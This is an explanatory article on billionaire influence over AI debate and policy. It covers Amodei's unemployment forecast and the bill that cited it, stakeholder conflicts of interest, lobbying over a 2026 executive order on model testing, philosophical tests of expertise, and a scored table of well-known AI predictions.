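# Billionaire influence on AI debate and policy: expertise, hype and who speaks for the technology

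## Who speaks about AI, and what it means to distort policy

A small number of people who build or own artificial intelligence (AI) have a large part in the public debate about it. These people, known as the *AI elite*, are the founders, chief executives and large investors whose wealth and decisions depend on AI. Several, but not all, are billionaires, and some trained as scientists. They give interviews, publish essays, testify to legislatures, call presidents and pay for election campaigns. Some promise abundance, some warn of mass unemployment or catastrophe, and a few do both. They also differ on regulation, which some oppose and others ask for. Critics argue that wealth gives these people more say over AI policy than their knowledge justifies, while their defenders reply that nobody knows the technology better.

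### A warning about jobs

On 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and, within one to five years, push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He described this as one very possible scenario and urged companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" it.

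Five months later, on 5 November, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The Labor Department would publish the figures. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), the senators cited Amodei's warning, among other forecasts, as the impetus. In the announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley said that within five years AI "could drive unemployment up to 10-20%", and he credited the projection to unnamed "experts". He may have had other forecasters in mind, but the range is Amodei's. Hawley kept the "could" but left out Amodei's name, so a reader of the announcement could not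 have known that the figure came from a man who sells the technology.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) went to committee on the day it was introduced. The following July, a senator from each party was pushing for better data on AI and work, and experts expected changed tasks more than mass unemployment, as Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Lichtenberg (2026) compared his statement with Amodei's in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory found that the situation of workers whose tasks Claude often automates had not worsened relative to other workers, although hiring of young people in such jobs had softened.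 Amodei's warning covers five years, ending in 2030, so it has not been proved wrong. Anthropic has not dropped it either, and that September Euronews reported the company's forecast for 2030 in *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

Amodei had a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that gives a speaker a reason to say something whether or not it is true. A warning that software will soon replace office workers is also a sales pitch to their employers, and Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his products. He raised the critics' reply himself, saying "You're just hyping it up." Hype here means a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. But he also proposed that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model should go to the government, and remarked that this was against his own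 economic interest. The bill that cited him would only have collected data, which would have helped to show if his warning was wrong.

### Training and stakes

When assessing a speaker, it helps to ask whether they have technical training in AI or a closely related field, and whether they gain if listeners believe their claim. The table gives short answers for the people who come up most often.

| Speaker | Technical training | Stake |
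|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics; former vice-president of research at OpenAI | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | Computer science degree, doctorate in neuroscience; Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures | Co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Sam Altman | Studied computer science without finishing; career in start-ups and investing | Chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT |
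| Elon Musk | Degrees in physics and economics | Founder of xAI, a rival of OpenAI |
| Marc Andreessen | Computer science degree; co-wrote an early web browser | Venture capitalist with AI holdings |
| David Sacks | Degrees in economics and law | Venture capitalist with AI holdings; White House AI adviser until March 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks | Left Google in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of neural networks | Professor; founder of a non-profit for AI safety |
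| Yann LeCun | Pioneer of neural networks | Professor; at Meta until 2025, then founder of an AI company |
| Stuart Russell | AI researcher and co-author of a standard textbook | Professor and campaigner for AI safety |
| Arvind Narayanan | Computer scientist | Professor; co-author of a book on false AI claims |
| Emily Bender | Computational linguist | Professor; co-author of a book against AI hype |
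| Steve Bannon | None | Podcast host with a political following |

The sums at stake are very large. In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money, compared with $730 billion for OpenAI at its last round, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper added that the stock-market listings planned for that year could make Musk the first trillionaire. Sacks had a different kind of conflict, because he held public office. According to Michigan Public (2025), he sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI while he shaped policy for that sector. Government waivers permitted this. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics, called them a sham. In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump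 Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from an advocacy group, still listed the defence firm Anduril and the coding start-up Replit among Craft's investments.

Not every case is this clear. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, yet his position and reputation rose with the company's. Professors have stakes too, in grants, book sales and their standing as prophets or sceptics, though these are smaller by many orders of magnitude. Nor does training settle arguments. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the same body of work, and the first two warn of catastrophe while LeCun has long dismissed such fears. (Training is also a rough measure, since a person may have studied computer science without ever having trained a large model, or may discuss the subject competently without being able to do the work.)

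Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, is a useful test of the scheme. He told Axios that AI would eviscerate entry-level jobs for people under 30, which is roughly what Amodei said. He has no AI company to promote, which removes one reason to doubt him, but he also has no special knowledge of the matter, so his claim adds no evidence. Likewise, a conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim but doesn't prove it false.

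Lawmakers should keep listening to people with a stake in AI, because much of the evidence is inside their companies. In 2023, by the Stanford AI Index's count, industry released 51 major machine-learning models and universities released 15. Anthropic knew that its Mythos model had unprecedented ability in cyberattack before any legislature could have, and it chose to limit the release. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for speaking out on the grounds that producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming." A legislature that ignored him on principle would lose evidence and write worse laws. But knowing a model well is different from knowing how it will affect employment, and Amodei and Anthropic's chief economist disagree on that subject.

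Another defence of company control does not depend on founders having special knowledge. On an Undark podcast, the writer Greg Beato, who co-wrote a book with the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, argued that companies cannot decide the future of AI alone because customers have to choose their products. He thinks regulators often learn the real risks only after release, much as carmakers built engines before taillights. The journalist Adam Becker answered that market success is no democratic mandate, and that markets handle harm to outsiders badly. Beato's argument is a good reply to the claim that a few men are imposing a technology on everyone, but a weaker one to somebody who loses a job to a product that other people bought.

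### Three meanings of "distort"

In general, distortion is the difference between actual beliefs or policy and what they would have been if speakers' influence had depended on evidence and the public's interests instead of wealth. People who complain of distortion may mean that the public has false expectations, that some voices and options get more weight than they merit, or that the law is different from what it would otherwise have been. Any of these can be true without the others.

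False expectations are the easiest to study, because researchers can ask people what they expect of AI and compare the answers with the evidence or with what later happens. Even a sincere founder who hedges a forecast can leave the public with a false belief if the hedge is lost when the forecast is repeated.

Unequal weight is harder to pin down, because it concerns what people discuss more than what they conclude. It works partly through framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out, for example by describing AI as a race, a market or a danger. It also works through agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems and options come up at all. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* offers the term *narrative power* for companies' use of resonant stories and personal clout to make one way of talking about AI seem natural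 and to shape what researchers produce. The essay traces this power to two causes. Officials treat chief executives as impartial experts because of their jobs, even though those jobs are the reason for caution. Universities depend on the companies for computing power, which lets the companies steer research. One of the essay's examples is a White House roundtable on 12 September 2024, where officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia without any academic or civil-society groups. This example is weaker than it looks because the meeting was about infrastructure, so it made sense to invite firms that build data centres.

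Scholars who study such stories have found patterns shared by opposing camps. *The Compulsory Imaginary (2026)* compares public essays by two rival AI chief executives and finds the same structure in both, despite their firms' different attitudes to risk. It attributes this structure to the executives' position rather than to public-relations strategy. With only two essays, it is hard to rule out other causes, such as a shared Silicon Valley culture. *The Stories We Govern By (2025)* extends the criticism to people outside the companies. Those who fear extinction push for centralised control, "accelerationists" who want the fastest possible progress reject regulation, and some critical scholars think reform is futile. All of them talk as if AI's path were fixed, so the options in between get less attention. *AI Narrative Breakdown (2026)* argues more broadly that common stories set the bounds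 within which societies negotiate over technology. Close reading can show what a story leaves out, but finding out whether a lawmaker dropped an option because of it would require studying the lawmaker.

### Would the law have been different?

The accusation that the AI elite changed a law depends on a comparison with the law the same officials would have made without the elite's advocacy. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from earlier drafts, officials' prior positions, or similar places and issues where nobody lobbied.

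Policy that favors outspoken AI founders is not enough to show that they distorted it. Officials may have invited the founders because they already agreed with them, or both may have been responding to the same worry about China. Influence can also go unnoticed, since officials who expect a rich opponent may drop a proposal before anyone lobbies against it.

Billionaires' influence on policy is hard to estimate, even in a 2026 episode that had unusually good press coverage. After Mythos appeared, the White House drafted an executive order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for security testing up to 90 days before release. Many in Washington thought the order was settled, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He postponed it indefinitely that day, while executives were travelling to the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off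 an AI executive order*, attributed the change to calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration would make them compulsory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release.

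OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the order, so members of the AI elite stood on both sides, and this was not simply a case of billionaires overruling everyone else. Trump said he made the decision because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Semafor reported that the push against the order worked because it appealed to officials who already wanted fast development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office. Press accounts differ on whether Musk and Zuckerberg called before or after Trump told reporters of his decision.

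Trump signed an order after all on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement (O'Brien 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Lennett (2026) called the postponed draft nearly identical to the final text. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* identifies one change, a cut in the review window from 90 days to 30. The visible difference was therefore a twelve-day delay and a voluntary review that was 60 days shorter. The shorter review may matter a good deal to the people who do the testing, but the overall difference is still much less than the defeat that the news of 21 May suggested, and part of it might have happened without the calls.

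The episode also shows why *regulatory capture*, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense, is hard to prove. The accusation needs evidence both that the industry benefits and that the public loses. Critics could have accused Musk and Zuckerberg of blocking oversight that the public wanted, or OpenAI and Anthropic of welcoming a review that large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Oxford Political Review argues that technology companies have long asked Congress for regulation while fighting it through lobbyists and the courts. That would explain some calls for rules, but a company can want a rule that is also good for the public. The only way to tell is to compare who would have gained from the rule and from each alternative.

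### From a claim to a law

There are usually several steps between a founder's claim and a law, and each needs its own evidence. Assessing the claim itself requires the exact words, including any hedges, the speaker's stake, and what the evidence supported on that date.

For the press, the test is whom journalists quote and whether they keep the speakers' hedges. The Axios reporters used the word "bloodbath," which appears in none of their quotations from Amodei. By July 2026, Lichtenberg was writing of Amodei's "repeated warnings of an imminent white-collar bloodbath." Because people also form views from using AI at work, showing that coverage changed public opinion requires surveys before and after it, or experiments that show a claim to some people and not to others.

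Evidence of influence on lawmakers can come from witness lists, records of meetings and lawmakers' stated reasons. Hawley and Warner gave such reasons when they cited Amodei, but even that is imperfect evidence, since a senator who already wants a bill will look for a striking figure to support it. Money raises a similar problem, because donors often back candidates who would have won or agreed with them anyway. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, described rival camps of the industry spending against each other in the 2026 midterm elections. A main channel for this spending is super PACs, committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. For policy, the last step, the evidence has to show that the outcome would have been different without the influence.

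Some influence skips most of these steps. Sacks's call to Trump did not depend on newspapers, voters or donations, and outsiders know of it only because people close to the events talked to reporters. Studies that count quotations, witnesses and campaign spending will miss calls like this.

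## Which claims about AI need which kind of expertise

Whether a founder's training matters depends on what the founder is claiming. Amodei's research background is a good reason to listen to him on how language models behave. It is a weaker reason to listen to him on unemployment, and it gives him no special standing on who should pay to support the unemployed. Philosophers and sociologists have studied this problem for decades, usually in other cases, such as the radioactive contamination of sheep and claims about vitamin C, but their distinctions apply fairly well to AI.

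### Doing the work, discussing it and managing it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) asked in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* who should have a say in technical decisions that affect the public, such as whether to prefer nuclear power to coal. They thought their colleagues had shown that certified scientists should not decide alone, but had not shown where participation should stop. Their answer began with their own fieldwork. A sociologist who starts to study physicists knows no physics. With effort, the sociologist can gain *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss the field competently with its specialists and analyse what they do. Sociologists rarely go on to gain *contributory expertise*, which is enough to do the work of the field and add to it.

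People can have either kind of expertise without a degree. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in England, local farmers knew things about sheep and how rainwater runs off the fells that government scientists did not. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts and fault the scientists for not learning enough of the farmers' language to use their knowledge. A call-centre worker who has spent a year correcting a chatbot's mistakes could be in the same position as the farmers.

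Chief executives rarely do research themselves, and most fit better under what Collins and Evans call *referred expertise*, which is expertise gained in one field and applied in another. The head of a large physics project cannot do every team's work, but someone who has done research in a related science knows what such work involves and can manage it with more authority. Judging by their careers, Amodei and Hassabis have a good deal of referred expertise in AI and Altman has less. All three can also learn from staff who have contributory expertise, but only if they ask and the staff answer frankly.

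Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on matters outside their specialism. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and colds. Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign, but medical researchers tested the idea and did not find the benefits he promised. Ballantyne accepts that people may look into another field's questions, and objects only when they hold confident answers to them.

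Many questions about AI are what Ballantyne calls *hybridized*, meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Forecasting AI's effect on employment, for example, takes knowledge of both economics and what the models can do, so a computer scientist or an economist who relies only on their own field is trespassing on the other's.

People who judge questions outside their expertise can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences are seldom justified. Skills sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the same principle applied at both depths,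 while running a technology company and forecasting a labour market have much less in common. Even someone whose skills carry over lacks the other field's evidence.

The Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the objection that someone has to draw the boundaries between fields, and a profession could claim a question that it answers no better than anyone else. Collins and Evans admit to a similar gap. Someone must decide which fields are relevant before anyone can pick the experts within them, and they say they have almost nothing to offer on that choice. They have a better reply to critics who think that people can identify the real experts only with hindsight. Politicians must decide before the scientists agree, so they have to choose advisers on some basis, and experience in the matter at hand is a better basis than fame.

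### What an outsider can check

Suppose that two apparent experts contradict each other and the listener, a novice, cannot judge the subject for himself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper that most later philosophers of the problem start from, lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still have:

- the arguments the two experts give, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each;
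- what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including the degrees and posts they have awarded them;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Novices usually cannot check an expert's premises. Goldman suggests they watch experts debate instead, because an expert who rebuts every objection while a rival leaves objections unanswered probably knows more. He warns that novices can mistake a polished performance for knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to beat an expert every time unless the expert is also good at debating. This matters for AI because public speaking is a larger part of a chief executive's job than of most researchers' jobs.

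Counting heads seems safer, but Goldman himself had doubts about it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to what the guru's own word was worth. Goldman proves this with elementary probability. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two people's belief in it. A rational listener who learns that both believe *H* multiplies the odds on *H* by

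$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction is how much likelier the first person is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for the other person, given that the first already believes the claim. If the first fraction is 3, a listener who started at even odds should move to three to one. If the second person judged the matter separately and is equally reliable, the second fraction is also 3 and the odds rise to nine to one. But if the first person is a guru and the second a follower who would agree whether the claim is true or false, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at three to one. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

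When five chief executives make the same prediction and some of them are former colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent witnesses. The same is true of professors who trained in the same few laboratories. It is hard to tell how much weaker the evidence is because, as Levy points out, scientists rightly rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows a field well can say when they do so too much. A listener who suspects that the researchers who fear catastrophe are simply following Hinton, or that those who dismiss it are following LeCun, would need to know the field to find out.

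Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies paid only for studies of drugs that already looked good. Goldman adds that bias can distort a sincere person's views, and that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funds, in which case agreement within the field offers little reassurance. Levy objects that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias. Climate change deniers, for example, say that climate scientists depend on grants, and a novice has trouble judging whether a grant corrupts as much as an oil company's money does.

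Goldman puts most hope in track records as a way for ordinary people to judge experts. They cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. AI founders and their critics have made many dated predictions that people can compare with events. Levy replies that disputes usually end when results are this easy to see, so the test is least available in the long disputes where people need it most.

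Levy concludes that the five tests mostly extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people universities promote, and someone who doesn't will find other authorities. He is probably right about disputes in which both sides have distinguished scientists, such as the one over whether AI could cause human extinction. His argument is weaker against simpler uses of the tests. A layperson can find out that a speaker has never studied labour markets, or that he sells the product he is describing, and many claims about AI that reach the public fail such simple checks.

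### Four kinds of claim

Claims about AI fall roughly into four kinds: what a system does today, what systems will do by some date, how that will affect jobs and growth, and what governments should do about it.

The people who build and test a system have contributory expertise on what it does today. Its developers know how they trained it and where it failed in testing. Regular users know how well it performs on their own work, which the developers may never have tried. A chief executive can speak with authority about test results that staff have explained, but has less authority when "our model passed the exam for doctors" becomes "AI can replace doctors." The word "AI" makes this shift easier. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired for a 2025 report on AI research, borrows a comparison from Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. They ask readers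 to imagine a language whose only noun for bicycles, rockets and container ships is "vehicle". Almost any statement about what vehicles can do would be true of a few and false of the rest. Claims about released products are the easiest to check, since anybody can try the product.

Nobody has contributory expertise, in the strict sense, on what AI systems will do by a certain date, because the work has not happened yet. The nearest thing is knowing what is in training and how much computing power a company has bought. Chief executives know this, and it is evidence about the next model. They also decide when to release it, so some of their forecasts are announcements of plans. Their advantage shrinks over five or ten years, because progress also depends on competitors' decisions and on discoveries that nobody has made. Other specialists often expect slower progress than the executives do. A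 Forecasting Research Institute panel of computer scientists, economists and people from industry thought the fast timelines of AI company leaders were unlikely, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

AI researchers may have no special ability to predict the future either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers to forecast AI's progress and put a probability on human extinction. The paper argues that such questions treat researchers as having privileged access to the truth and hide how uncertain and divided they are.

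Claims about jobs and growth need economists, employers and workers as well as engineers. AI companies have useful evidence about which tasks their customers hand over to a model, but they cannot see whether those customers then dismiss anyone. Employers know their own plans, which in early 2026 did not suggest a collapse in employment. In March, Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reported on a KPMG survey of chief executives of large US companies. It found that 9% planned to cut staff that year because of their AI investments, 55% expected AI to increase their hiring and 36% expected no change. The survey counted companies, not jobs, so it cannot show whether the 9% would cut more jobs than the 55% would add. Executives also have no incentive to announce layoffs early. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*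 (Rogelberg, 2026) described executives who had so far seen no effect on either.

The phrase "AI expert" can mislead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports wide gaps between AI experts and the general public in what they expect for employment, the economy and healthcare. But an expert in machine learning is an outsider on wages, like most of the public, so these gaps don't necessarily show that the public is ignorant.

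Claims about what governments should do are partly factual. Lawyers and former regulators can judge whether an agency could enforce a licence, and engineers can judge whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous model. Company heads can say what compliance would cost them, though they have a reason to overstate it. But the choice also depends on how much risk people should accept, for whose benefit, and how much liberty is worth giving up for safety. Neither a degree nor having built the technology entitles anyone to settle those questions. Collins and Evans argue that experts' experience gives them a claim to settle the technical part of a decision, while everyone with something at stake, including scientists as citizens, has a claim to the political part.

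O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had just completed a graduate course in AI. People's attitudes to AI depended heavily on values and broad outlooks such as individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and distrust of technology. Those who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not explain their views on how to govern it. The students were more in favour of using AI than the public was, but no more in favour of regulating it. The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and people who have just finished a course are experts only in a loose sense. Still, the results suggest that two people could agree about what AI can do and want opposite laws.

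AI researchers also weigh the technology's benefits and risks differently from the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Yet both groups named the same three harms as most likely: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. Still, a lawmaker who consulted only researchers would hear about much the same dangers as the public would name, but from people much more likely to think the benefits justify the risks.

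### Amodei's warning in parts

Amodei's warning of May 2025 combined a technical forecast, an economic one and a proposal for a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue.

The warning assumes that AI systems will soon be able to do much of what junior office workers do. Amodei was well placed to judge this technical point because he knew what Anthropic was training and had run research before he ran a company. He was better placed to judge the next year or two than the end of the five-year range, for which no laboratory had models to test.

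The unemployment figure is an economic claim, because it depends on more than facts about models. Employers have to buy the systems, reorganise work around them, and cut posts when they could have kept the staff and produced more. The people who lose their jobs then have to fail to find others. Amodei could use the first of Ballantyne's defences and argue that economics has nothing relevant to offer, because no earlier machine could do so many kinds of mental work. He might be right, but showing that earlier automation is a poor guide requires knowing a great deal about it, so making that argument would still take an economist's knowledge.

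Anthropic employs an economist, Peter McCrory, who as of July 2026 saw no material rise in unemployment. He has the relevant training and was more cautious than Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who has the larger public platform. McCrory shares some of Amodei's conflict of interest because they work for the same company, though a company may gain from calming fears as well as from raising them.

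The levy is a political proposal. Anthropic can say whether it would be easy to collect, and tax economists can estimate whether the companies or their customers would end up paying. Voters and their representatives should decide whether the winners from AI owe the losers 3%, 30% or nothing. Amodei was arguing against his own financial interest, which makes it more likely that he was sincere but does not show that 3% is the right rate.

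Other people's agreement added little support to the forecast. When Senator Hawley repeated Amodei's unemployment range, he was like the follower in Goldman's example, since he would presumably have quoted the figure whether it was right or wrong.

Amodei could have stayed within his own field by making his claim conditional. Ballantyne notes that experts can avoid trespassing this way, and he gives the pattern "if some other field shows that *p* is true, then *q* follows." Amodei might have said that if employers use AI to cut jobs rather than expand, then models of the kind he expects would be able to do about half of entry-level office work. An economist could then have addressed the condition about employers.

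### The insider with a motive

The hardest speakers to judge are those who have both the best information and the most to gain. Goldman compares a novice judging experts to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses, who can ask whether each was at the scene and whether either has a reason to lie. When a company has not released a model, its staff have seen the evidence and hardly anyone else has, but they also have a reason to lie. Goldman would have the novice prefer the unbiased expert only when there is no other reason to prefer either one. Access to the evidence is such a reason, so his rule does not settle whom to believe.

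How much a listener can learn from an insider's statement depends on how much more likely the insider is to make it if it is true than if it is false. A chief executive who says that the next model will be astonishing would probably say so either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the listener learns almost nothing, however much the executive knows. An executive who says that the next model is late, or has failed a safety test, would be unlikely to say so if it were untrue. An insider's knowledge makes a statement more valuable only when their motives would not have led them to make it anyway.

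It is often unclear which statements about AI serve the speaker. A warning that a product is dangerous sounds like an admission, but it also signals to investors that the product is powerful. Companies' actions are easier to interpret than their statements. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting the release of Mythos, which is better evidence of the model's skill at cyberattack than a press release would have been, though not conclusive, because the restriction also brought publicity. Outside testers can reduce the guesswork if they have full access to the models and do not depend on the companies they test.

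Listeners can also compare how sure people are with how close they are to the research. Collins and Evans observe that scientists in the middle of a dispute, who constantly hear the counter-arguments, are slow to become certain. People one step away, who hear a simplified version, become certain sooner, an effect the two sociologists call "distance lends enchantment". O'Donovan and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI, and recommend scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. A chief executive who gets summaries from staff may be one step away in this sense. If he sounds much surer than the researchers who report to him, his extra confidence probably does not come from extra evidence.

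In late October 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors at 67 leading US universities for Axios and Syracuse University. Axios' *Expert survey* reports that 56% called AI companies' leaders somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. A suspicion at the time was that big firms wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Axios put "Don't trust tech CEOs on AI" in its headline, which goes beyond the question, since the professors were not judging what executives said about the technology. The sincerity of a call for regulation is also not a matter of computer science. The professors' answers have more weight on things they study, such as the quality of deepfakes, which 95% of them already considered advanced. Most of them (72%) were optimistic about where AI would end up.

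Newer surveys have approached the subject less directly. The 2025 report Brooks contributed to came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Its panel of 24 researchers also surveyed 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About 170 of these chose to answer the questions on hype, and 79% of them disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer, as *AI Perception vs. Reality* acknowledges. The question also did not cover who was to blame for any mismatch. Models have improved a great deal since, so some claims that looked exaggerated then may not now.

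O'Donovan and colleagues received answers from a much larger sample, 4,260 researchers, in June and July 2024, though the response rate was under 8%. They asked what one thing about AI worried each person most and sorted the answers by topic. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Hype accounted for 5.1%, the concentration of power in a few hands for 3.9%, and a threat to human existence for 3%. These results do not contradict the professors' answers from 2023, because a researcher can distrust executives and still worry more about something else.

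## How founders', researchers' and sceptics' predictions have turned out

Goldman's test of track records can be only partly applied to AI. Founders, researchers and sceptics have made dated predictions about it for a decade, but many of the best-known ones have no probability attached, some have no real deadline, and for a few it is unclear what would count as coming true.

### Scoring a prediction

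People can score a prediction only if it has a date, a checkable outcome and a probability. Without a date, the speaker can always ask for more time, and if the outcome can't be checked, people can still argue about whether it came true after the date has passed. Speakers most often leave out the probability, which makes a claim such as "AI could do this by 2027" consistent with whatever happens.

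The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each event, take the stated probability *p*, subtract *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the mean over all *n* events:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If three speakers predict the same three events and only one happens, a speaker who says 90% each time scores (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.54. A second speaker, who says 40% each time, scores (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.23. A third, who says 50% each time, scores 0.25 whatever happens. If all three events had happened, the first speaker's confidence would have given her a better score than the second, 0.01 against 0.36.

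Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Anyone can get close to 0 by predicting that things will stay as they are.

Founders sometimes attach a probability to their predictions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he was 70 or 80% confident that in two, three or maybe four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely. If he meant 75%, his Brier score (the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better) will be 0.06 if the prediction comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it does not. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, Axios reported in May 2026. Both forecasts are still open.

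### Ten predictions

The table lists ten well-known predictions and how each stood in late 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI with the range and flexibility of a human mind.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
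| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Wrong on most readings |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Too vague |
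| Gary Marcus, New Year 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, New Year 2025 | Valuations of big AI companies could start to fall in 2025 | Wrong |
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that works like a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | Right on a loose reading |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong on the date |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with 10–20% unemployment, in one to five years | Still open |

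Several of these verdicts depend on definitions, and the verdict on Amodei's forecast about code depends on them more than most. He told the Council on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that after twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The twelve-month prediction cannot be proved wrong, because it only states a possibility. The 90% prediction had a deadline of 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He also expected programmers to go on deciding what the software should do and whether a design was secure. Business Insider's report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), led with the hedged twelve-month prediction, saying that AI, "and not software developers", could be writing all the code.

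If Amodei meant the whole software industry, he was wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, using a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* dates that figure to the end of 2024. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) puts AI's share of the company's new code at 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% the following April, with engineers approving what the AI wrote.

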